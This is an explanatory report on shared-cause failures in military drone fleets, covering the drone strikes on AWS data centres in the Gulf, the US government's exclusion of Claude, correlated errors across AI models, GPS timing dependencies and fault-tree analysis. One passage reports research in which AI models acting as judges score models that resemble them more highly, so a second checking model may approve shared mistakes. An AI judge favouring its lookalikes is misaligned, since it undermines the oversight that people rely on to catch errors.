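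heise online's *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones* counted 25 interrupted services and 34 others with problems. Several large UAE banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem reported disruption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

Accounts differ on how far the disruption spread. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) describes it as regional and global, while *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) calls it localised and limited, unlike earlier AWS outages caused by software. Chan's description fits the reported failures better, since nearly all of them were in the Gulf.

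The damage lasted much longer than an ordinary outage. In April, Bahrain lost a second zone, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Work was continuing on the other two UAE zones, which suggests that the one still running in March had later developed problems too. Most customers had already moved elsewhere.

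### Why three zones were not enough

The zones in a region are some distance apart and have separate power, cooling and network connections. This separation protects well against a failed transformer or a fire in one building. If each of three zones were down 0.1 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, at least two would be down together for only about a minute and a half a year.

That calculation does not apply to an air campaign, in which one attacker can target several sites on the same day. The zones in a region are all within 100 km of each other so that data can pass between them quickly. A drone as fast as the Shahed covers 100 km in about half an hour. The distance between zones protects against floods and local power cuts, but it offers little protection from an enemy with enough drones to send one to each site.

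Redundancy also failed inside the burning building, because firefighters had to cut the backup power along with the mains. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said that an attacker could also take a data centre offline by destroying some of its chillers (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

Even an undamaged zone may lack the capacity to take over the work of damaged ones. If three zones are each two thirds full, any two can carry the whole load, but one alone can carry only half of it. The operator then has to decide which customers' work to stop.

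AWS said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its redundancy was designed to withstand. Customers had some responsibility too, because AWS expects them to arrange their own remote backups. Some could not easily do so because, as Christian points out, the law often requires banks, hospitals and government agencies to keep data within national borders to protect it from foreign access. Their data therefore stayed within range of the drones.

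### Iran's reason and the effect on military users

Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosted US military work there. Fars, an Iranian news agency, said the purpose was to find out what part such centres played in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. AWS declined to comment on the claim.

The US military uses AWS, but that does not establish that it used the three damaged sites, and Iran had an interest in presenting a civilian target as a military one. DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* reports that AWS did not directly answer when asked whether the sites held American government or military work, and that the Pentagon did not immediately respond. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that AWS keeps classified and sensitive government work in the United States, but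 that the sites could have held contractors' data or data not used in operations.

The effect on Bahrain's government may have been larger. Material published by AWS suggests that Bahrain had moved about 85 per cent of its government data to the region since 2019. It could have kept copies elsewhere, and the losses in September affected only data with no copy outside the region.

Kahn reported in March that outsiders did not know whether the strikes had affected US military computing. No evidence of such an effect seems to have appeared since, and no public report links the Navy's drone boats to the damaged sites. The strikes show that an enemy can destroy several zones of a commercial cloud region, but there is no documented case of a drone fleet failing as a result.

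Cable damage could extend such a failure beyond the region. Gorman warned that the number of fibre routes in the Middle East has not kept pace with the number of data centres. Seventeen submarine cables pass through the Red Sea, and if they were cut, a base could lose its connection to a distant, undamaged data centre.

### When a supplier or government withdraws a model

Military systems can also lose an AI model without any damage to computers. In February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using products from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, an AI model the military had used since 2024.

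The Pentagon accessed a special version of Claude, Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms. Several news organisations reported that the military used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during the strikes on Iran. Losing Claude would therefore affect analysts and planners ashore sooner than a boat at sea.

The dispute concerned Anthropic's two contractual bans on using Claude, one for mass surveillance of Americans and the other for lethal autonomous warfare. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department to require "any lawful use" in all its AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

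The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of both sides' reasons. Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. Hegseth maintained that no supplier should have a veto over military decisions. On 24 February he gave the company three days to accept his terms, and it refused.

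In a four-page memo setting out the security case, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and described the model as a "black box" controlled by a hostile party. Michael also said that the company had wanted the Pentagon to call for permission whenever it needed an exception to the two limits, and that an executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

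Anthropic replied that it had no technical means of doing what Michael feared, because once the Pentagon or its contractor has installed a model, the company cannot see users' questions, alter the model or shut it down. The court found that the government had offered nothing to rebut this. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and based its case on a loss of trust in the company.

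Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under a 2010 procurement law. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion under a separate 2018 law. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

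At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, had considered future versions as well as the installed one. "AI three months from now will be totally different," he said, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach". Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would agree. The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force in the meantime.

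For anyone who depends on a model, the technical finding matters as much as the legal result. If the court's account is right, Anthropic could not have cut off Claude overnight, the way SpaceX can refuse a terminal on its network, but it could have declined to provide the next version. A refusal of that kind causes a slow failure, more like a shortage of spare parts than a lost link. Users who reach a model through the supplier's own servers are more exposed, because the supplier can stop responding to their requests.

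The customer's government could act much faster. The federal personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and three days later the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to its contractors. Two units with separate hardware and contractors could both lose the model under the same order.

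### How models share mistakes

A model that stays available can still be a shared cause of failure. Identical copies of a model normally make the same mistake on the same input. Boats using the same model see an object from different angles and in different light, so they have some chance of correcting one another. But if the training pictures did not include a type of mine, every boat may miss it from every angle.

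Buying a second model protects against errors less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions and a job-applicant screening task. On one of the question sets, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent if they had guessed at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but large, accurate models shared many errors even when they had neither in common.

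*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64 per cent of the questions and would share a wrong answer on about 1.3 per cent, so they would agree on about 65.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, their similarity is about 0.42, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The published measure also uses how confident each model is in each option. Across about 130 models, the more capable ones had more similar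 errors. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. A second model that checks the first one's work may therefore approve the mistakes they share.

Some test questions in both studies have wrong answer keys, so two models that both answer such a question correctly appear to share an error. This inflates the measured similarity of good models, though it probably does not explain all of it. Today's models are much stronger than those of 2025 and make fewer mistakes, but nothing in either study suggests that the remaining mistakes are more independent.

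The percentages do not transfer directly to drones. Language models learn from much of the same public text, while a navy's mine detector learns from a small, specialised set of sonar or camera images. Two suppliers with their own images could produce more independent models than two language-model companies, but the models could be less independent if both suppliers start from the same public vision model or receive the same images from the navy. *Beyond Accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) found that image-recognition networks with different designs failed on many of the same pictures, far more than chance would explain. The study used everyday objects, so it supports the general concern but gives no figure for mines or ships.

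The 60 per cent figure is also easy to misuse. It is the chance that two models give the same wrong answer once both are wrong, whereas a fleet owner needs the chance that both are wrong in the first place. It is therefore not a beta factor. If each of two detectors misses a fraction p of mines and their misses have a correlation ρ, the probability that both miss a mine is:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

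With p = 0.1 and illustrative correlations, the results for 1,000 mines are:

| Detectors | Mines that both miss |
|---|---|
| Independent, ρ = 0 | 10 |
| Partly related, ρ = 0.5 | 55 |
| Identical and given the same images, ρ = 1 | 100 |

In the middle case, a second detector still removes almost half of the misses, which may be worth its price. But a planner who assumed independence would expect to miss ten mines and would actually miss 55. A navy can measure the correlation by running both detectors on recordings of known objects and counting the joint misses. The recordings should include waters and mine types that neither supplier used in training, because a shared gap is most likely to appear there.

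### Local computing, distant copies and a second supplier

Each of these defences deals with a different failure.

| Defence | Data centres destroyed | Supplier or government withdraws the model | Models share an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local computing | Helps while power and cooling last | Helps if the navy may keep using its copy | No help |
| Copy in a distant region | Helps if the cables still work | No help | No help |
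| Second model supplier | Helps only if it uses other data centres | Helps after testing, unless an order covers both | Helps partly |

Local computing best protects the functions that a mission needs within hours, such as planning and coordination. A few servers at the base or on a ship can run them, usually with smaller models. These servers need electricity, and one drawing 2 kW, including cooling, would cut the fuel supply of the drone unit with ten days of generator fuel to about seven and a half days. Local computers can also fail with the rest of the base in a blackout, and they cannot easily replace a large data centre for training models.

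A distant copy suits work that can wait, and AWS's experience in the Gulf is good evidence that it works. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers re-established themselves in other regions by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel through 5,000 km of fibre and back, a delay that hardly matters for work such as planning tomorrow's mission.

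The navy has to make the copy before an attack. Sending 17 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 38 hours, and after an attack the source may no longer be there. The navy also needs reserved computers where the copy is kept, because many customers move at once when a region fails. The head of an AWS partner company told Haranas that computing capacity for AI was already scarce. If a host country's data laws forbid the copy, the navy needs to get an exemption in peacetime.

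Arranging a second model supplier takes the most preparation. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before they approve it, so a contract with an untested supplier would not give the military an immediate replacement if it lost the first. The second model also has to run in different data centres. Some of the military's use of Claude ran on AWS, and a rival model in the same data centres would have been lost in the same strike.

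Using two detectors together produces more false alarms. If each raises one on 5 per cent of harmless objects and the boat investigates whatever either reports, it could investigate almost 10 per cent of them. To avoid this, a fleet could run one model on every boat and keep the other tested and ready ashore. This protects the fleet if the model in use is withdrawn, but not against errors that nobody has noticed. The fleet could instead put the second model on a few boats and send them over areas that the others have already searched.

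## Tracing hidden dependencies

A backup protects a fleet only if it does not depend on the same service as the equipment it replaces. Shared dependencies rarely appear on a diagram of the fleet itself, because they often lie with a supplier's supplier. Engineers look for them in several ways, most commonly with fault trees.

### One fleet with two links

A fault tree traces an unwanted event to its causes through AND gates and OR gates. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, while the event above an OR gate happens if at least one of the events below it does.

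Suppose operators can reach a fleet of drone boats by satellite or by a radio link through a relay aircraft. In a fault tree for this system, the top event is the loss of all contact with the fleet. An AND gate below it connects two failures, that of the satellite link and that of the radio link, because both must occur for contact to be lost. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that causes the top event and in which every failure is necessary. The only one in this tree is the failure of both links.

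The analyst then puts an OR gate under each link and lists the services that the link depends on. In this illustrative fleet, any one of three failures stops a link.

| Link | Failures that stop it |
|---|---|
| Satellite | Satellite network outage (N), broken internet cable to the shore station (C), loss of GPS (G) |
| Radio | Faulty shore antenna (A), no relay aircraft on station (R), loss of GPS (G) |

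GPS is on both lists because the satellite terminal uses it to work out where it is, and the radios use its time signal to take turns on a shared channel. Pairing each failure in one row with each in the other gives nine combinations. If a plus sign means "or" and multiplication means "and", they reduce to five:

(N + C + G)(A + R + G) = G + NA + NR + CA + CR

"G and G" reduces to G. The combinations that pair G with another event also drop out, since G alone is enough to cause the failure. The fleet still has two links, but one of its five minimal cut sets now contains a single event.

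Suppose the satellite network is down 0.1 per cent of the time, the cable 0.2, the antenna 0.4, the relay aircraft 0.6 and GPS 0.05. An analyst who knew only how often each link failed would multiply the satellite link's 0.35 per cent by the relay link's 1.05 per cent and expect about 19 minutes a year without contact. The expanded tree gives about 4.6 hours, nearly all of it from GPS, which both links need.

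The tree can also include shared causes that nobody has identified individually. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that stops when any two of its three components fail. It adds four single events to the three ordinary pairs of failures: three that each disable two components and one that disables all three. These events need not be equally likely. If all three components share maintenance procedures but only two share a room, those two are more likely to fail together.

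However, a fault tree contains only what the analyst thought to include. The analyst in the example finds the overlap only by asking where the radio gets its time, which the radio's data sheet may mention in one line or not at all.

### Why losing GPS can silence a radio

Each GPS satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts the time. A receiver compares the arrival times of several signals to solve for four unknowns, three for its position and one for its clock error, so it normally needs four satellites. The same calculation sets the receiver's clock to within a small fraction of a microsecond. A receiver at a fixed, known position needs only one satellite to set its clock, which has made GPS a cheap source of precise time for many kinds of equipment on land.

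In many mobile phone networks, masts and phones take turns on the same frequency. Neighbouring masts must stay within about 1.5 microseconds of a common time, or one transmits while the next is receiving. Many military radios share a channel in time slots or hop between frequencies on a common schedule. Power companies use GPS time to compare the alternating current at distant substations. On a 60 Hz grid, a timing error of 46 microseconds looks like a one-degree phase shift in the current. Operators can run a grid without these measurements, but they have less warning of instability.

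GPS time can also be wrong while navigation works normally. In January 2016, when the US Air Force retired an old satellite, a software error led some GPS satellites to broadcast a time correction that was wrong by 13 microseconds. Receivers do not use that correction to calculate position, so navigation on ships and aircraft was unaffected, but telephone companies had hours of alarms and some digital radio broadcasts in Britain were disrupted. A fleet owner who checked GPS only by the accuracy of the boats' positions would have missed the error.

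When equipment loses the signal, it relies on its own clock, which drifts. The table shows how long the drift would take, at a constant frequency error, to reach the mobile network's limit or a 100-microsecond margin in an illustrative time-slot radio.

| Clock | Typical error | Reaches 1.5 microseconds after | Reaches 100 microseconds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quartz | One part in a million | 1.5 seconds | 100 seconds |
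| Quartz in a temperature-controlled oven | One part in a billion | 25 minutes | 28 hours |
| Small atomic clock | One part in 100 billion | 42 hours | 116 days |

These delays can hide the dependency. If a navy blocks GPS for ten minutes in a trial, boats with oven-controlled clocks lose satellite navigation at once, but their radios pass the test and would fail only if the blocking lasted into the next day. Laprie and colleagues distinguish failures that operators detect from masked ones, which leave an error hidden until something else exposes it. A drifting clock is a masked failure unless the radio warns its crew that it has lost the time signal.

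### Jamming and the substitutes for GPS

GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, and their signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground, so a much closer transmitter on the same frequency can drown them out over a wide area. In the example fleet, a jammer that degrades navigation also limits how long the backup radio will keep working, and it may prevent a satellite terminal from finding its position after a restart.

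The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and that Russian electronic warfare contributed to the losses. The estimate does not separate drones that lost GPS from those that lost their control link, so it shows the scale of the problem but not how often the two fail together. Russian and Ukrainian forces have since flown large numbers of small attack drones that receive commands and send video through a trailing optical fibre, which is immune to jamming. GPS interference has also disrupted civilian flights. In 2024, Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, Estonia, for a month after interference prevented two of its aircraft from landing.

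Most substitutes replace either position or time, and a fleet may need both.

| Substitute | Position | Time | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other satellite systems, such as Europe's Galileo | Yes | Yes | Frequencies close to those of GPS, which the same jammer may block |
| Antenna that suppresses signals from a jammer's direction | Yes | Yes | GPS itself |
| Inertial instruments | For a limited time | No | A correct starting position |
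| Onboard atomic clock | No | For days or longer | A correct setting before departure |
| Stronger signals from low-orbit satellites | Usually less precise | Yes | The company that runs the satellites |
| Long-wave transmitters on land | Within range | Yes | A government willing to run them, and mains power |
| Optical fibre from a national time laboratory | No | At fixed sites | An unbroken cable |

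Using four satellite systems protects a receiver against a faulty satellite or an error in one system's control centre, but much less against jamming. Low-orbit signals are harder to jam, but if they come from the company that also provides the fleet's data link, a contract dispute could end both. For the radios in the example, the simplest remedy is an atomic clock, which removes G from the radio branch for months at a time. However, it typically costs thousands of dollars, far too much for the cheapest drones.

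### Lists of questions and what they leave out

Classifying connections by type can help an analyst think of dependencies that are missing from the tree. The best-known scheme comes from *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (2001), by Steven Rinaldi, James Peerenboom and Terrence Kelly. One of their examples is Galaxy 4, a single communications satellite whose failure in 1998 cut off service to most American pagers. Their four types appear below with examples from a drone fleet.

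| Type | What connects the two systems | Example from a fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | A material or energy | Fuel for the boats |
| Cyber | Information | GPS time for the radios |
| Geographic | A shared location | Both links' antennas on one mast |
| Logical | Anything else, usually human decisions | A government order to restrict service |

Excerpts of the article reprinted by Penn State World Campus describe a power line and a telephone cable hung under the same bridge. Neither depends on the other, but one explosion could cut both. A diagram of supply relationships would not show this. Types of dependency can also overlap. GPS time is a cyber dependency, but jamming is geographic because it affects every receiver within range, whatever the receiver is for.

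Logical dependencies are the weakest part of the scheme in practice. *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses* (Petit and Lewis, 2016) reported that analysts had relegated them to a "catch-all category" of human factors and rarely included them, and that most tools worked in isolation from one another. *Logical interdependencies in infrastructure* (Yu, Shin and colleagues, 2024) still described how to measure them as under-explored. An analyst in Kyiv who listed only equipment and data flows would have missed the speed caps on Ukraine's satellite terminals.

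Aircraft makers use a stricter procedure called common mode analysis. It is one of the techniques in SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), the industry's main guide to safety assessment. Analysts examine the AND gates of a fault tree because each one rests on the assumption that the branches below it fail independently.

*On the Use of Qualitative Methods for Common Cause Analysis* (Johansson, Tengroth and Hjelmstedt, 2014) describes how Saab applied common cause analysis to military aircraft. The engineers rewrote each gate as a claim, for instance that no single failure may prevent both manual and automatic activation of the emergency battery. They then checked the claim against a list including external supplies, software, connectors, location, wiring routes, manufacturer and environment. For the battery claim,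 they found two circuit breakers of the same technology from the same manufacturer.

The engineers accepted the breakers because their failure rates met the design requirements, which is a weak reason because one breaker's failure rate does not show how often both fail together. Zone-by-zone inspection of the aircraft, a companion method, revealed more serious problems. For example, the pipes of redundant hydraulic systems ran through the same clamping point, so the engineers rerouted them. Saab now does this inspection on computer models because such faults are expensive to correct once an aircraft is built.

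For the drone fleet, the claim would be that no single failure can stop both the satellite link and the radio link. An engineer who reached "external supplies" on the checklist would have a good chance of identifying GPS as a shared dependency. But Johansson and colleagues call the method time-consuming, and while an aircraft maker can inspect nearly everything it checks, a fleet owner cannot inspect a satellite company's control centre for shared parts.

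Idaho National Laboratory's consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering works back from outcomes to their causes. A team first chooses a few outcomes that the organisation could not tolerate, such as losing contact with every boat during a landing. It then traces the systems, people and suppliers that could cause each one, and considers where an adversary could interfere. Finally, it changes the design so that the outcome cannot follow even if the adversary gets in. This concentrates scarce experts on the worst cases and, unlike a list of random failures, accounts for an intelligent opponent. However, if the team leaves an outcome off its list, nobody traces the causes. Because the method is built around digital sabotage, the team may also pay little attention to an expired contract or a shared fuel depot.

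### Two networks that need each other

A fleet depends on its suppliers, and those suppliers can also depend on each other. For example, a power grid and a communications network can be mutually dependent, because the grid's controls need communications and the communications equipment needs electricity. Damage can then pass back and forth between them.

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) presents a simple mathematical model of how failures spread between two networks. Each station in network A and its one partner in network B depend on each other. A station works only if it belongs to the main connected part of its own network and its partner works. When some stations in A fail, their partners in B fail too. This cuts off more stations in B, whose partners in A then fail, and the process repeats until no more stations fail.

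The model has an exact solution for two random networks with the same average number of links per station, k. Let p be the fraction of stations that survive the initial damage and S the fraction still working at the end. For a single network:

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))

For the two dependent networks, the equations reduce to:

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

The bracket is the chance that a surviving station has a connection to the main part of its network, and the square is there because it now has to be connected in both. A single network keeps a main part as long as p is above 1/k. The dependent pair needs p to be above 2.4554/k. With four links per station, the formulas give these results:

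| Stations that fail at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, dependent pair |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | None |
| 70% | 9% | None |

The single network shrinks gradually as initial failures increase, and disappears only when they reach three quarters of its stations. The dependent pair collapses abruptly when initial failures reach about 38.6 per cent. Just before that point, 31 per cent of the stations are still working, so an operator who extrapolated from smaller failures would not expect a complete collapse.

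Hubs, which are stations with very many links, are known to make a single network more resistant to random damage. In the model, however, two networks that depend on each other are more fragile when they have a few large hubs and many small stations than when all stations have similar numbers of links. This is because a hub can depend on a poorly connected station in the other network, and it fails when that station fails.

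The threshold is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large network. In a real one, chance blurs it over a range of damage levels whose width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of stations. A network of 10,000 stations would come close to the theory, but in a group of 24 boats and their relays, the same amount of damage could be harmless in one case and ruinous in another.

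### Why connections alone can mislead

Electrical engineers object that grids do not fail as they do in the model, where damage spreads between linked stations. When a line fails, its power immediately takes other routes, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away.

In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern US grid and compared the loss of connections with the size of the blackout in a model of power flows. On average, the two measures followed similar trends, but their correlation across individual failures was only 0.48. Many disturbances that cut less than 10 per cent of the connections to generators caused very large blackouts.

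In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) challenged Buldyrev's conclusion more directly. They paired a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid with a communications network of similar layout and removed 5 per cent of the nodes at random. They then varied the proportion of grid nodes that had a communications partner.

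| Assumption about the two networks | Effect of connecting more nodes |
|---|---|
| Connections only, as in Buldyrev's model | Harmful |
| Power flows, communications have reliable batteries | Helpful |
| Power flows, communications may fail where power is short | Helpful |
| Power flows, loss of communications immediately stops the grid node | Harmful |

Communications helped because the control centre could see which lines were overloaded and reduce supply or demand before they failed. Buldyrev's model includes the harm a connection can do but not this benefit. Korkali and colleagues consider the last case in the table unrealistic for a well-designed grid, whose engineers try to prevent that kind of failure.

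It may be quite realistic for a drone fleet. A satellite link could make a fleet more fragile if its boats are steered by hand over the link, since they then resemble the grid node in the last row. The same link could make a fleet more capable if its boats follow planned routes, which is closer to the cases where connection helps.

Simple connection models remain in use largely because they need little data. *Topological Performance Measures as Surrogates for Physical Flow Models* (2013) notes that physical models of a grid require far more data and are often impractical for examining many failures in a large system. A navy usually has no such data about its suppliers. It can use a connection model to identify services that deserve a closer look, but Hines's result is a good reason not to use the model to estimate the size of a failure.

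### Why the map stays incomplete

Even a simple model needs a list of who depends on whom, and the Pentagon does not have one. GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025) reports that more than 200,000 suppliers help produce the Pentagon's weapons and other goods, and that the department's efforts to trace them give little insight into the vast majority. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, the average defence supply chain has five to six tiers, but the department cannot see beyond the second. The main contractors generally cannot see past their direct suppliers.

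The number of suppliers a buyer cannot see grows quickly with each tier of the supply chain. If every company had ten suppliers and none overlapped, five tiers would contain 111,110 companies, and a buyer who could see two tiers would know 110 of them, or 0.1 per cent. Real companies share many suppliers, so the total is smaller. But an analyst of common-mode failures is looking for those shared suppliers, and many of them are probably in the tiers the buyer cannot see.

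Dependencies stay hidden partly because companies keep their supplier lists secret. A list can reveal a company's costs and help competitors, and a contractor may fear that the customer will buy directly from its suppliers. Some Pentagon officials told GAO that suppliers already had the information and could provide it. Others expected that getting it would cost too much or that suppliers would refuse. The department had never tried requiring it in contracts.

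In January 2025 the Defense Business Board, which advises the Pentagon on management, recommended practices that leading companies use to see into their supply chains, such as concentrating on the most important programmes first. GAO found that the Pentagon had made no organisation responsible for adopting them. In January 2026 the department replied that a new supply-chain risk group should do the work, and expected to finish by June. GAO still listed its recommendation as open at that point.

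Concentrating on important programmes is sensible, but it could miss a shared supplier. If two programmes each trace their own supply chain and don't share the results, neither learns that both rely on the same chip factory or cloud region. GAO was also mainly concerned with foreign suppliers. A record of each part's country of origin would help find Chinese components, but it would not reveal that two American radios both rely on GPS for timing.

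Dependency maps also go out of date. Suppose a navy records 200 dependencies correctly and each has a 2 per cent chance of changing in any month, as suppliers switch cloud providers, replace components or merge. After a year, about 43 of the 200 entries would be wrong. The navy would not know which, so it would have to check them all again.

An enemy who stole a complete and current map of dependencies would know which service to attack. Keen (2026), a former US homeland security official, still makes the case for mapping in *Infrastructure Interdependencies Create Risk*, arguing that governments do not comprehensively map how dependencies, including those on satellite timing, behave under stress, while adversaries can do so for themselves. The foundation that republished the article campaigns for alternatives to GPS, but the argument does not depend on that cause. If an opponent can find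 a shared service by patient research, the owner gains little by remaining ignorant of it.

The electricity industry has a compromise that lets researchers study how the grid fails without being able to identify where. Hines and colleagues used grid data from a US regulator that releases it only on request, and their copy had the actual locations removed. A navy could similarly let each supplier keep its own detailed records and ask all of them the same few questions, such as where their equipment gets its time and how long it works without that source. Two answers would be enough to find the single event in the example fleet's tree.

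## Designing fleets to keep working when a shared service fails

Once an analyst has found a service that both of a fleet's links need, a designer can remove the dependency, store a reserve, add a different means of doing the job, divide the fleet so that it doesn't all depend on one service, or plan in advance how the fleet will do less. These options are much the same for power, satellites, software and AI models.

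### Five ways to limit a shared failure

Removing a dependency is the most thorough option, because a boat that never uses a service is unaffected when it fails, but the boat usually loses some ability. The Mayflower Autonomous Ship, an uncrewed research vessel, crossed the Atlantic in 2022 on its second attempt. During the first, a metal coupling on its generator failed, and staff ashore spotted the fault over the data link before it became catastrophic, according to *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships* (Panter and Falcone, 2022). Without the link, they would have had no warning. But Panter and Falcone also point out that transmitting less has a military benefit, because an enemy can use a ship's radio signals to find it.

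A reserve keeps a system working through any outage that ends before the reserve runs out. *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment* (Gorman and Payne, 2019) lists five resources that an autonomous ship needs to keep or regain control: time, knowledge, readiness, material and energy. Fuel is a reserve of energy, and a stored map or mission plan is a reserve of knowledge. Some reserves expire, such as the encryption keys for secure radios, which must be changed regularly. If a new key loads wrongly on an uncrewed vessel, somebody has to correct it remotely, which may be impossible if that radio was the vessel's only link.

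Gorman and Payne point out that a different means of doing the same job can be sturdier than the original, even if it is less efficient. A slow radio that carries only orders and position reports is a poor replacement for satellite broadband, but it may be enough to bring a fleet home.

Planned degradation means deciding beforehand what the fleet gives up first. One operator with 24 boats has no time to work this out during an outage. An illustrative plan for a fleet of survey boats could look like this:

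| What still works | What the boats do |
|---|---|
| Fast link and GPS | Send live video and accept steering commands |
| Slow link and GPS | Send positions only, accept new orders, store the video |
| GPS only | Follow the stored plan until a set time, then return |
| Fast link only | Slow down while operators guide them by video and landmarks |
| Neither | Stop clear of shipping lanes and wait |

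### Splitting 24 boats between two networks

Dividing the fleet is often the cheapest of the five options, because it may need no extra equipment. Suppose a navy has 24 boats and can choose between two satellite networks, each down 0.1 per cent of the time. The table shows how many hours per year all or exactly half of the boats would be out of contact. In two of the rows, the networks share a tenth of their outages, perhaps because both use the same ground station.

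| Arrangement | All 24 out of contact | Exactly 12 out of contact |
|---|---|---|
| All boats on one network | 8.8 hours | None |
| Half on each, unrelated outages | 32 seconds | 17.5 hours |
| Half on each, a tenth of outages shared | 53 minutes | 15.8 hours |
| Both networks on every boat, unrelated outages | 32 seconds | None |
| Both networks on every boat, a tenth of outages shared | 53 minutes | None |

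Splitting the fleet across two networks doesn't change the average number of boats out of contact. Whether it helps depends on how many boats the mission needs. If 12 boats can still search the area, though more slowly, the split cuts the time with no mission from 8.8 hours a year to 32 seconds. If the mission needs 20 boats, the split doubles the lost time to 17.5 hours a year, because an outage on either network now stops the mission.

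The navy also has to split the boats assigned to each task between the two networks. If every mine-hunting boat used one network and every patrol boat used the other, an outage of the first network would stop all mine-hunting.

### Do separate teams make separate mistakes?

The table is based on the assumption that a buyer can avoid related outages by choosing two suppliers. Researchers have tested this assumption directly for software. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the majority answer. The method relies on the assumption that the programs will fail on different inputs.

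*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases before it entered the experiment, and then ran on one million more. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. But more than one version failed on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent, and on two of those tests eight versions failed together.

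Some of the mistakes were ones anyone might make. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, which is zero or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The common faults did not come from shared teaching either, since those in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities.

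The participants were students writing short programs, which critics could object to, but Knight and Leveson replied that the participant with the most experience of such systems had also made several of the common mistakes. They cautioned that their result concerns one application and "does not mean that N-version programming does not work".

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical explanation the year before. Some inputs are harder than others, and they are hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. The chance that one program fails is the average of θ over all inputs. For two programs it is the average of θ²:

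P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is how often two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice they fail together more often than that, even if their teams never speak to each other.

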